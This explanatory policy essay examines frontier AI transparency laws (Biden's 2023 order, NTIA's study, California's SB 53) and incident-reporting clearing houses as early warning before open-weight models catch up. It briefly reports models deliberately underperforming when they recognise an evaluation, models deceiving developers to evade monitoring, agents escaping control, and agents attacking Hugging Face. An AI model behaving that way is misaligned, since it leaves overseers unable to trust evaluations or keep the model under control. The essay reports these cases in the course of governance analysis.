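# Frontier AI Transparency and Incident Reporting as Early Warning for Governments When Open Models Catch Up

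## Closed frontier models, open-weight models and early warning

Frontier AI transparency rules require frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, to disclose the dangers those models may carry. The best-known of these developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such rules. The details differ, but a company must usually write down how it looks for and limits severe risks, describe the abilities and safeguards of each major new model, and notify a public authority when something goes badly wrong.

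Critics doubt that transparency and incident reporting rules achieve much, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to match the leading closed models within months. If a dangerous capability will soon be freely available, it is not obvious why a government should make a few companies report on it. One possible benefit is that officials learn what is coming while they can still prepare. Whether this works depends on how capabilities spread and what officials do with the information.

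### Closed and open-weight models

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own service, which may be a web page, an app or an API (application programming interface) that lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore watch how people use the model, refuse requests, tighten safeguards, close an account or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude as closed, and Google's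 Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and several Chinese families, including DeepSeek and Kimi, as open. Some companies develop both kinds. Google keeps its stronger Gemini models closed, and OpenAI has published the weights of a model that scores well below its best.

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, examined the consequences of publishing weights. "Dual-use" models have both ordinary uses and seriously harmful ones. Once the weights are out, users can train the model further on their own data, which costs far less than building a model from scratch. Some will use this to remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model and cannot take it back. Even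 if a hosting site deletes the file, people who already have it can share it. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could stop the copying.

Open-weight models are also useful to organisations such as hospitals, which can run them on their own machines without sending patient data to anyone. The contrast between closed and open-weight models is not sharp. People get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests, and the largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, so legal takedown demands can have some effect.

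People disagree about whether developers' loss of control over open-weight models is a defect. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot revoke access or update the safeguards. Supporters consider it a strength that no single company decides who uses these models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, also suspect that the large closed developers want rules that would shut out competitors. The dispute intensified in July 2026 after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) described it as more about who may build, copy and distribute AI than about what AI can do.

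### Diffusion and the open-weight lag

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the developer that first achieved it to others. Rival companies reproduce it in their own closed models, but open-weight release spreads it furthest because nobody controls who receives it. Over time, the same capability also needs less hardware. NTIA noted in 2024 that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B, an older model nearly nine times its size, on a number of tests.

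The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch AI thinks this figure may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models do worse on tests whose questions are private. The figure also comes from an index that combines many tests to measure general ability, so the lag for any one hazardous skill could be shorter or longer.

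### Restricting a capability, and telling a government about it

If a state forbids its frontier developers to let their models help with a dangerous task, and they comply perfectly, an open-weight model from a company outside its jurisdiction may still do the same task some months later, and nobody can switch it off. The rule will then have delayed access to that help by only a few months, and the companies that obeyed it will have lost money and customers. A delay of a few months can be worth having, so the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter clickyquack overstated the case in writing that American regulation by itself "will accomplish exactly nothing" because Europeans would happily turn to cheap, open Chinese models. But the objection to relying on restriction alone is serious, and it gets stronger as the lag between closed and open models shortens.

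A rule can also require developers to tell a government that a capability exists, without restricting the capability itself. California's legislature has tried both approaches. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created a regulatory framework to prevent catastrophic harms from the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and is far narrower. An analysis for the California Assembly described it as a light-touch bill that relies on transparency.

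The objection from open models is weaker against disclosure requirements. What officials learn from disclosures stays true after a comparable open-weight model appears, and it may matter more then, because some protections work whichever model an attacker uses and don't require control over its weights. If tests show that a model can help an untrained person assemble a pathogen, for instance, a government can press firms that sell made-to-order DNA to check what their customers are ordering. NTIA gave other examples, such as restrictions on physical materials and better filters against fraudulent emails.

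Analysts at CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, drew the same conclusion about cyberattacks, citing Anthropic's decision to hold back a model called Mythos while sharing dangerous capabilities with defenders first. They suggested that if this practice spread, the lag would give defenders time to prepare, but they also saw a problem in deciding who counts as a defender.

Reporting and restriction can also work together. A government that wants to stop the release of a future open-weight model must act before the weights are public, so it needs early warning that the capability is coming. But a report protects nobody by itself, and the objection holds if officials file it and do nothing.

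### Early warning as a chain of five steps

Early warning means information that reaches someone able to respond before a hazard is widespread. It takes five steps, and a storm forecast has all of them:

1. *Someone sees the hazard.* Forecasters notice a storm forming at sea, three days from the coast.
2. *They report it.* They send a warning to the county's emergency office.
3. *The agency understands it.* Staff there work out that the storm will arrive at high tide and flood the road to the hospital.
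4. *Someone acts.* The county moves the patients and tells people in low-lying streets to leave.
5. *Protection arrives in time.* The patients and the residents are on high ground before the water rises.

Early warning from closed frontier models is valuable only if governments use it to prepare before open-weight models catch up, since the warning itself does not prevent that. A failure at any step between the warning and the response wastes the work done before it. Even an accurate warning is useless if no one in government can interpret it, or if the government lacks the means to respond.

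A developer's testers might find that a new closed model can break into common software without human help. The developer tells a public body, called the receiving agency, whose engineers assess which hospitals or water companies run that software. The agency or the software's maker releases a fix, and the hospitals and water companies install it before an open-weight model can also break into the software.

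Unlike a weather forecaster, who has no stake in the storm, the developer who sees the hazard first is usually also selling the model.

Here, "in time" means that protections are working before an open-weight model matches the closed model's capability. Epoch AI measures the lag from the closed model's release, but the developer's own tests may reveal a capability earlier. Suppose testers find it one month before release and an open-weight model matches it four months after release. If the developer reports it at once, the government and defenders have five months to put protections in place. If the developer waits until release day, they have four, and each further week of delay leaves them one week less.

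In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that the public deserves disclosure closer to when a company notices an advance. The article applied the same reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that a company should immediately tell biosecurity experts and officials if it finds that its model can explain new routes to them.

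### Where the idea came from

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced a federal reporting duty in the United States (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use models to report to the government on an ongoing basis. The reports had to cover current and planned training, protection of the weights, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself, among other things.

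For most models the duty began at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, with a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI estimates that the general threshold was nearly five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, so Biden was aiming at the next generation of models. The design was ambitious in its seeing and reporting steps, and part of the information it required concerned models that did not yet exist. That information went to the government and not to the public.

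The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, and its stated purposes were the availability of safe and reliable AI, national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. In a separate section on open weights, Biden asked the Commerce Department for a study. The study, which NTIA wrote and released on July 30, 2024, connected the two subjects. NTIA (2024) called the capabilities of closed models "currently good indicators" of what open-weight models might later do. It recommended that the government encourage audits of closed models that were ahead of the open ones, and require such audits where it had the authority. It called the interval before open models caught up the "policymaking runway". This interval mattered because a capability may be impossible to remove from circulation once it appears in an open-weight model.

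NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It proposed a routine of collecting evidence, evaluating it, and acting on it. For each risk, the government would choose an indicator to watch, a threshold, and a set of responses to consider once the indicator crossed the threshold. This routine covers most of the five-step chain.

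NTIA also acknowledged that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from these models or to respond to them effectively. Closed models were only one of several indicators. A specialised biological tool may have a small fraction of the parameters of a leading chatbot, so reports on chatbots may give no warning of it. Closed models would also be of little use as an indicator if open-weight models took the lead, a possibility that NTIA wanted the government to track.

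The reporting duty did not last. On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making it a standing regulation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter, according to the law firm Steptoe. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, which removed one of the proposal's two legal bases. He later brought back a weaker form of advance notice. Under an order he signed on June 2, 2026, developers may volunteer new models for a 30-day government review before other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers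 decline to take part.

California took a different route to disclosure. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley for advice on governing generative AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on June 17, 2025. It starts from what an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for proof may be unprepared or too late to act.

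To resolve this, Bommasani and colleagues recommended policy that produces evidence. Developers would publish more about their models, outside researchers would get access to test them, whistleblowers would have protection, and a reporting system would collect cases of harm. Regulators could often respond to those cases under existing powers, and the cases would show where they needed new ones. Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill. Their argument that the risks had grown relied heavily on frontier developers' own model reports, including Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an internal "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. So voluntary disclosure was informing policy advice before any state required it.

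SB 53 follows this reasoning. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, Ziosi (2026) traced the law's approach to the California Report and said it aims to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. That purpose overlaps with early warning, but legislators can use a model report years after its publication, while an agency trying to act before an open-weight release has only the months of the lag between closed and open models.

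## The argument for reporting after diffusion, premise by premise

Supporters of reporting duties think them worth having even if open-weight models match the closed ones within months. The argument for that position has six premises, and different writers have defended different ones:

1. *Closed frontier developers meet new hazards first.* A dangerous capability turns up in one of their models before it turns up in a model that anyone can download.
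2. *Legal duties make developers tell.* Without the duty, the government would learn of the hazard later or never.
3. *What they tell is true and useful.* The report is accurate, and officials can work with it.
4. *The information arrives early enough.* Defenders have time to prepare before an open-weight model has the same capability.
5. *Someone acts on it.* An agency or company with the means to respond does so.
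6. *The information stays useful once open models have caught up.*

If all six premises are true, reporting duties reduce the harm people do with open-weight models, even though the duties don't stop anyone from releasing one. The first five must all hold for each hazard. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, a warning would lead to timely protection in about one case in three. The critics' point about open models bears mainly on premises 4 and 6.

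### Who meets a hazard first

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year because chips and training methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) worked out what this trend means for who discovers dangerous capabilities. The paper, first circulated in November 2023, remains the fullest defence of premise 1.

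They distinguish two effects of rising training efficiency. The access effect is that smaller and smaller budgets become enough to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every budget, including the largest, buys a better model than before. Suppose a company that spends heavily on training, a mid-sized firm and a university group all keep their budgets constant. As efficiency rises, the company is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability X. By the time the mid-sized firm can do the same, the company may have a model with a worse capability, Y. Eventually the university group can train a model with X too. So X spreads to all three, while the next hazard still appears first at the company with the most computing power.

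The model is conceptual, with no measured slopes, and it makes simplifying assumptions. One is that people use only models they have trained themselves, which stops being true once a developer publishes a model's weights. The reasoning also doesn't show that heavy spenders keep their models closed. If the leading company published its weights on the first day, discovery and diffusion would happen at the same time. Premise 1 therefore also requires that the leaders keep their best models closed. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentator complained that this was becoming the norm, with OpenAI releasing an open model weaker than its own GPT-5 and Meta hinting that it might keep its most advanced models to itself.

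Some hazards may still start in open models, including those from the specialised biological tools that NTIA mentioned. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues accept that similar tools could matter for bioweapons.

The lead could also shrink. Where extra spending no longer makes models more useful, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller companies catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little room left to improve. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects "meek" models, trained on modest resources, to approach the performance of the best models across AI in general. If that happens, large companies will give less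 and less advance notice of what small ones can do.

The first developer to have a capability may also not be the first to know about it. If it doesn't test thoroughly, it can release a model without noticing what the model can do, and outsiders, some of them malicious, may find out before the developer does.

### Whether developers tell, and whether the report is right

Companies have reasons not to tell governments about dangerous capabilities they find in their models. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues set out the main reasons in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for which they interviewed 66 experts from governments, companies and research organisations. A company that reports a dangerous capability risks leaking its trade secrets and damaging its reputation. It may even risk prosecution, since a tester who gets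 a model to work out nuclear secrets could be breaking the law by receiving them. Many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements, and in 2024 no law protected them as whistleblowers. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that Congress should require developers of the most capable models to report, and should legally protect people who do.

This premise has support from people who dislike most AI regulation. The commentator in AI Frontiers opposed restrictions on open models but was willing, if necessary, to require frontier developers to commission outside evaluations before release and share the findings with government institutes. The commentator argued that governments with an early "heads up" would be less likely to pass sweeping rules in a panic.

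A company can avoid a duty to report findings by not looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that laws covering only models with dangerous properties reward developers for not investigating those properties. They preferred a trigger based on the company, such as spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and which tests it had used, so it would have to reveal if it had barely tested.

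Governments can also test models themselves, and the better their tests, the less a reporting duty adds. The UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, both test frontier models. But Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that outside evaluators often have less access than the developer's own testers, and that companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. Government testing could therefore replace a report on a hazard that shows up readily in a finished model, but it is a poor substitute when the hazard appears during training or only after probing that requires access to the weights.

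Premise 3 is weaker than premise 2, because an honest report can still be wrong. Several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed doubted that existing tests capture the risks they worry about, and some said that a test written for one company's model often can't easily be used on another's. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately underperformed when they recognised that they were being evaluated. It is also unclear what companies should report. One of the experts' strongest points of agreement was that terms such as "dual-use capability" are vague, which can lead nervous companies to report everything, overwhelming the agency, and others to report nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that society will have to rely on developers for much of its knowledge about frontier models for the foreseeable future, even with regulation and many more independent auditors.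 That is a reason to want reports and to check them, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

### Time to prepare, and the danger of helping imitators

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. Heim and Pilz write in a shorter summary of this work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, that large developers should warn governments so that governments can prepare during this period.

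But a disclosure might shorten the critical period. Once a company announces that its model can do something, rivals know that it is possible and worth pursuing, and attackers know which models to try to steal or copy. O'Brien and colleagues, who take this concern seriously, think defenders can get ahead of a misuse only if malicious actors either don't yet know that the capability exists or have no access to a system that has it. A public report makes it more likely that they know, and the release of an open-weight model with the capability gives them access.

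This objection is strongest against public model reports and much weaker against confidential ones. But outside researchers can't check confidential reports. Lawmakers who want both accuracy and surprise have to decide what to publish and what to share only with officials.

### Acting on the warning, before and after open models catch up

The fifth of the six premises has the least to do with AI developers. O'Brien and colleagues list ways to act on a warning. For example, governments could check whether the power grid's computer systems need strengthening, and cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous system. But O'Brien and colleagues also found in 2024 that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that act autonomously or deceive people, while biological and cyber risks at least fell to agencies with relevant experience.

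Governments may be able to do little with a warning about some hazards. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker one. Where attack has such a built-in advantage, Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare ways to slow diffusion, including tighter control over who gets large amounts of computing power. In those cases, reporting helps only by showing that a restriction is urgent.

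Premise 6 contains two claims. The first is that a report on a hazard remains useful after an open-weight model has the same capability, because some protections work against any model. The second is that the duty to report remains useful, because the leading developers will by then be dealing with the next hazard. The performance effect supports the second claim, and Heim and Pilz conclude that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

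Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection from open models by imagining a world in which models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They concede that regulating only the largest developers would then be inadequate, and that they have no very good answer to how to regulate everyone else. They still think regulating the largest developers would be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own and would probably also be among the best tools for defence. I find this a convincing case for continued reporting, but other measures would have to deal with the harm from older capabilities, such as the large investment in protecting critical infrastructure that they also recommend.

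### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues designed their proposed system to make premises 2, 4 and 5 true. They assume that good tests exist or will exist, so the proposal doesn't address premise 3. They borrow the pattern from computer security, where people who discover a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately so that a fix is ready before the flaw becomes public.

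The finder, who may be an employee of the developer, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government tester, reports the capability to the developer and to a coordinator. The coordinator is preferably a government office with secure channels, a standard form and the power to protect people who report. O'Brien and colleagues want a legal deadline for developers and point to existing rules on cyber incidents, some of which allow 72 hours and others only one hour. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency that leads on that kind of risk. That agency runs a working group of defenders, which checks the finding and organises a response. The coordinator keeps hazards that belong to no agency, such as models that copy themselves, until someone more suitable takes them on.

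In the worked example, a company finds partway through a training run that its new model has become far better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA repeats the company's evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then work with the company, using the model itself to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country develops a comparable model and attacks, with minimal effect.

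The good outcome depends on having a year for patching. Reporting during training gains some time before release, but the plan still looks much less secure given that Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models at four months.

A second example addresses the weak point in premise 1. Improvements to an open-source biological design tool make it noticeably better at helping someone design a pathogen. The clearing house can accept reports from independent researchers, so the government can follow progress in the field and develop countermeasures gradually. A law that puts duties only on frontier developers would miss this case.

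In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) turned the proposal into a plan for Congress. They proposed putting the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which was already receiving reports under Biden's order, and giving it 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They expected most of the early reports to come from five to ten companies. They argued that the system should collect reports on capabilities as well as incidents, because incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, while capability reports are meant to prevent incidents. The budget is small by federal standards, but it covers only the office that sorts the reports. The agencies that patch systems or stockpile medicines would need separate funding.

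### Extending the clearing house to models inside the company

Mehta's paper applies the clearing house to models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Companies often run these models before releasing anything, and they may be the most capable models the companies have, yet most regulation begins only when a product reaches the market. Covering internal models improves early warning because a report on one can start the response weeks or months sooner.

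The first layer of Mehta's system, Layer A, keeps the finders, the coordinator and the defenders. Reports would cover dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as the theft of weights, and failures of a model's intended values. Each working group would write its response plan in advance, so that everyone's role is settled before an emergency. The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies that no single company could see. For example, if the same trick for defeating safeguards worked at two developers within a short period, the coordinator would treat this as a warning about the whole industry.

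Layer B borrows from Basel III, the international rules that made banks hold more capital after the 2008 financial crisis. Riskier banks must keep larger buffers, and riskier AI deployments would similarly face stronger controls, such as isolation from networks, limits on the tools a model can use, or compulsory audits. Mehta proposes three measures to set the size of the buffer. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

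ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is a score from 0 to 1 for how autonomously the model acts, and *R* is a score from 0 to 1 for how many systems and people it reaches. A very capable model in a sealed environment would score close to zero, so Mehta adds a minimum value of *R* for powerful models. The second measure counts hours of expert testing and discounts those in which testers had poor access. In the example weighting, an hour with full access to the model's weights counts as 1 and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2, before a further discount for testers who aren't independent. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

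The objection from open models is stronger against Layer B than against Layer A. Layer A produces knowledge that a government can use no matter who builds the next dangerous model. Layer B restricts only the participating companies, and Mehta leaves the problem of companies that refuse to comply to future work, so Layer B does little about an open-weight model from a developer outside the system. It may still reduce accidents at the participating companies.

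Mehta acknowledges several problems with the design. The measures are uncalibrated estimates, companies could game them, and the analogy with banking is imperfect because no central bank can rescue the world from a dangerous model after it has spread. The coordinator could also become dangerous if a government used safety reports for surveillance or to punish companies it disfavours politically. To limit this risk, Mehta would restrict by law what officials may do with the data and make the system expire unless legislators renew it. For now, the proposal is for a voluntary pilot. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor CAISI has the power to require AI incident reports, and Mehta describes CAISI as currently putting innovation first.

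### An illustration in days

Part of the dispute over premises 4 and 6 is about timing, and a simple model helps. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Count the days from the moment when a closed developer discovers that its model has a dangerous capability:

- *d* is the day on which the developer's report reaches the government.
- *k* is the day on which the government would have found out without the report.
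- *r* is the number of days that the response takes, from learning of the hazard to working protection.
- *L* is the day on which an open-weight model with the same capability appears.

Exposure is the number of days the open-weight model is available before the protection is in place. With the report it is max(0, *d* + *r* − *L*), and without the report it is max(0, *k* + *r* − *L*). The max counts a negative result as zero, because protection that is ready early leaves no exposure. In one example, the report arrives on day 15, the government would otherwise learn on day 90, and the response takes 180 days.

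| Open-weight model appears | Exposure with the report | Exposure without it | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 195 | 270 | 75 |
| Day 120 | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| Day 240 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the first two rows the report saves *k* − *d*, or 75 days, regardless of the lag. In this model the report therefore keeps its value when the lag is short and loses it when the lag is long, because the government would be ready by day 270 without it. The critics are still right that things get worse as the lag shrinks. Total exposure grows, and the 75 days saved are half of it when the open-weight model appears on day 120 but little more than a quarter when it appears on day 0.

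The result fails without a report, because the government then learns on day 90 whatever the law requires. A false report can be worse than none. If officials trust a company's assurance that its model is harmless and don't discover the truth until day 150, exposure in the middle row rises from 150 days to 210. A report that arrives on day 15 but goes unread until day 90 has no benefit. If nobody ever acts on a report, exposure continues indefinitely in both columns.

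The saving also disappears when *k* is as small as *d*, which would happen if government testers found the hazard at about the same time as the developer. The first row makes the generous assumption that the government takes 90 days to learn about a capability that anyone can already download. If officials tested every important open-weight model within 20 days of its release, *k* would be 20 in that row and the report would save only 5 days. So a very short lag can reduce the value of reporting after all, if governments are good at testing open models.

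The same calculation can include the risk of imitation. If publishing the report brings the open-weight model forward by 40 days, from day 120 to day 80, exposure with the report rises from 75 days to 115, and the report shortens exposure by only 35 days. If it brings the model forward by 75 days, the report has no benefit, and beyond that it increases exposure. A confidential report to a clearing house avoids most of this risk.

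In the model, every attacker also has the same start date and every defender the same speed. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops both assumptions. Some attackers won't wait for an open release, because they can steal a model's weights or copy its abilities by training on its answers. In Commey's analysis, early access for selected defenders has value only if they finish deploying protection before the public release and before such attackers get an equivalent model. Commey treats the defenders' deployment time and the attackers' time to an equivalent model as random, each with a constant daily chance of ending, while the developer sets the public release date in advance. In the baseline, Commey assumes that a sophisticated attacker takes about 1.05 years on average to get an equivalent model.

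If defenders need six months on average to respond, we can combine that figure with the middle row of the table to estimate the chance that a given defender is ready before any such attacker and before the open-weight model appears. That chance is about 37% if work starts on day 15 and about 12% if it starts on day 90. By this estimate, the report roughly triples a defender's chance of being ready in time, but most defenders would still be ready too late.

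Faster responses would help as much as earlier reports. In the middle row, cutting the response from 180 days to 105 would reduce exposure to 75 days without a report, the same as with the report alone. It would also shorten exposure to hazards that no developer disclosed. With both the report and the faster response, the protection would be ready on day 120, when the open-weight model appears.

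## What developers must disclose, and to which governments

Frontier AI laws call for four kinds of document, which differ in how much warning they can give. A safety framework sets out the developer's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it looks for, which test results would trigger a response and what that response would be. A model report accompanies the release of one model and covers its test results and safeguards. An incident report describes an event that has already happened, such as an agent escaping its operator's control. A confidential summary of risk from internal use covers models the company runs for its own research or engineering, some of them months away from sale.

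A framework shows officials what a company would consider alarming, but not whether anything alarming has happened. Model reports contain findings that defenders can use, but may come out only on release day. The internal-use summary can reach a government before the company releases the model, so it is the closest thing in California's law to the clearing-house reports that O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

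### Who must report in California

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes any training the developer adds later. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

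The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
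- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers a model that attacks a power company by itself, but not one that coaches a human criminal through the same attack. A developer could therefore find that its new model makes ordinary hackers far more dangerous and have no duty under SB 53 to report it. Companies that publish such findings go further than the law requires.

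The law's definition of catastrophic risk also supports continued reporting after open models catch up. It excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A model's explanation of a dangerous procedure therefore doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if a textbook already explains the procedure, but it still counts if the only other source is an open-weight model.

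### What Californian developers publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

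The California Legislature chose the topics a framework must cover and left the content to the companies. It did not say how dangerous a model has to be before a company must add safeguards. But a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, so its voluntary commitments become enforceable. This gives companies a reason to promise little, because an exact commitment is easier to break than a vague one.

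The law's "transparency report" describes a particular model, and a company's system card can serve as one. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic information that would not warn anyone about a hazard: contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

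Both kinds of company may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. No agency has to check a report before the model goes on sale.

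### What goes only to the Office of Emergency Services

Large frontier developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer informs Cal OES in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. The duty covers only assessments the company has made, so a company that assesses little has little to send. The company's framework must explain how it assesses risk from internal use, but this only partly closes the loophole.

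All frontier developers, large or not, must report incidents, usually within 15 days. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, provides a portal for both kinds of report, and the public can also use it to report incidents. An incident report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use.

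A critical safety incident is any of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

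Under California's law, deception by a model is the only incident that developers must report before anyone is hurt or property is lost. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured, even though the developer can't recall the stolen copy. If an agent escapes and breaks into another company's computers, the developer need not report it unless someone is injured, the damage reaches the catastrophic scale, or the agent's deception fits the fourth definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

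The law's stated purpose is broader than these definitions. The Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reporting would help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. However, discovering such a capability in testing does not count as a critical safety incident. The company might mention the discovery in an internal-use summary or a model report, but it has no separate duty to tell the state at once.

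### What Cal OES may do with a report

Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but it isn't required to.

The rules for internal-use summaries are stricter. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision that lets it forward incident reports does not mention these summaries. This secrecy lowers the risk of imitation, but it also makes the summaries, which are the documents most likely to arrive early, the least certain to reach the hospitals or water companies that would have to prepare. Cal OES does have ways to reach such defenders, since the cybersecurity centre that receives its AI reports also enrols public bodies in a national network for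 sharing information on cyber threats.

The public can't obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, combined report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The report need not cover the internal-use summaries, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety. It can help legislators see whether the law works, but it will come too late for most defenders.

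SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company, demand more documents or order a change to a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report required information, misleads the public or violates its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for each violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

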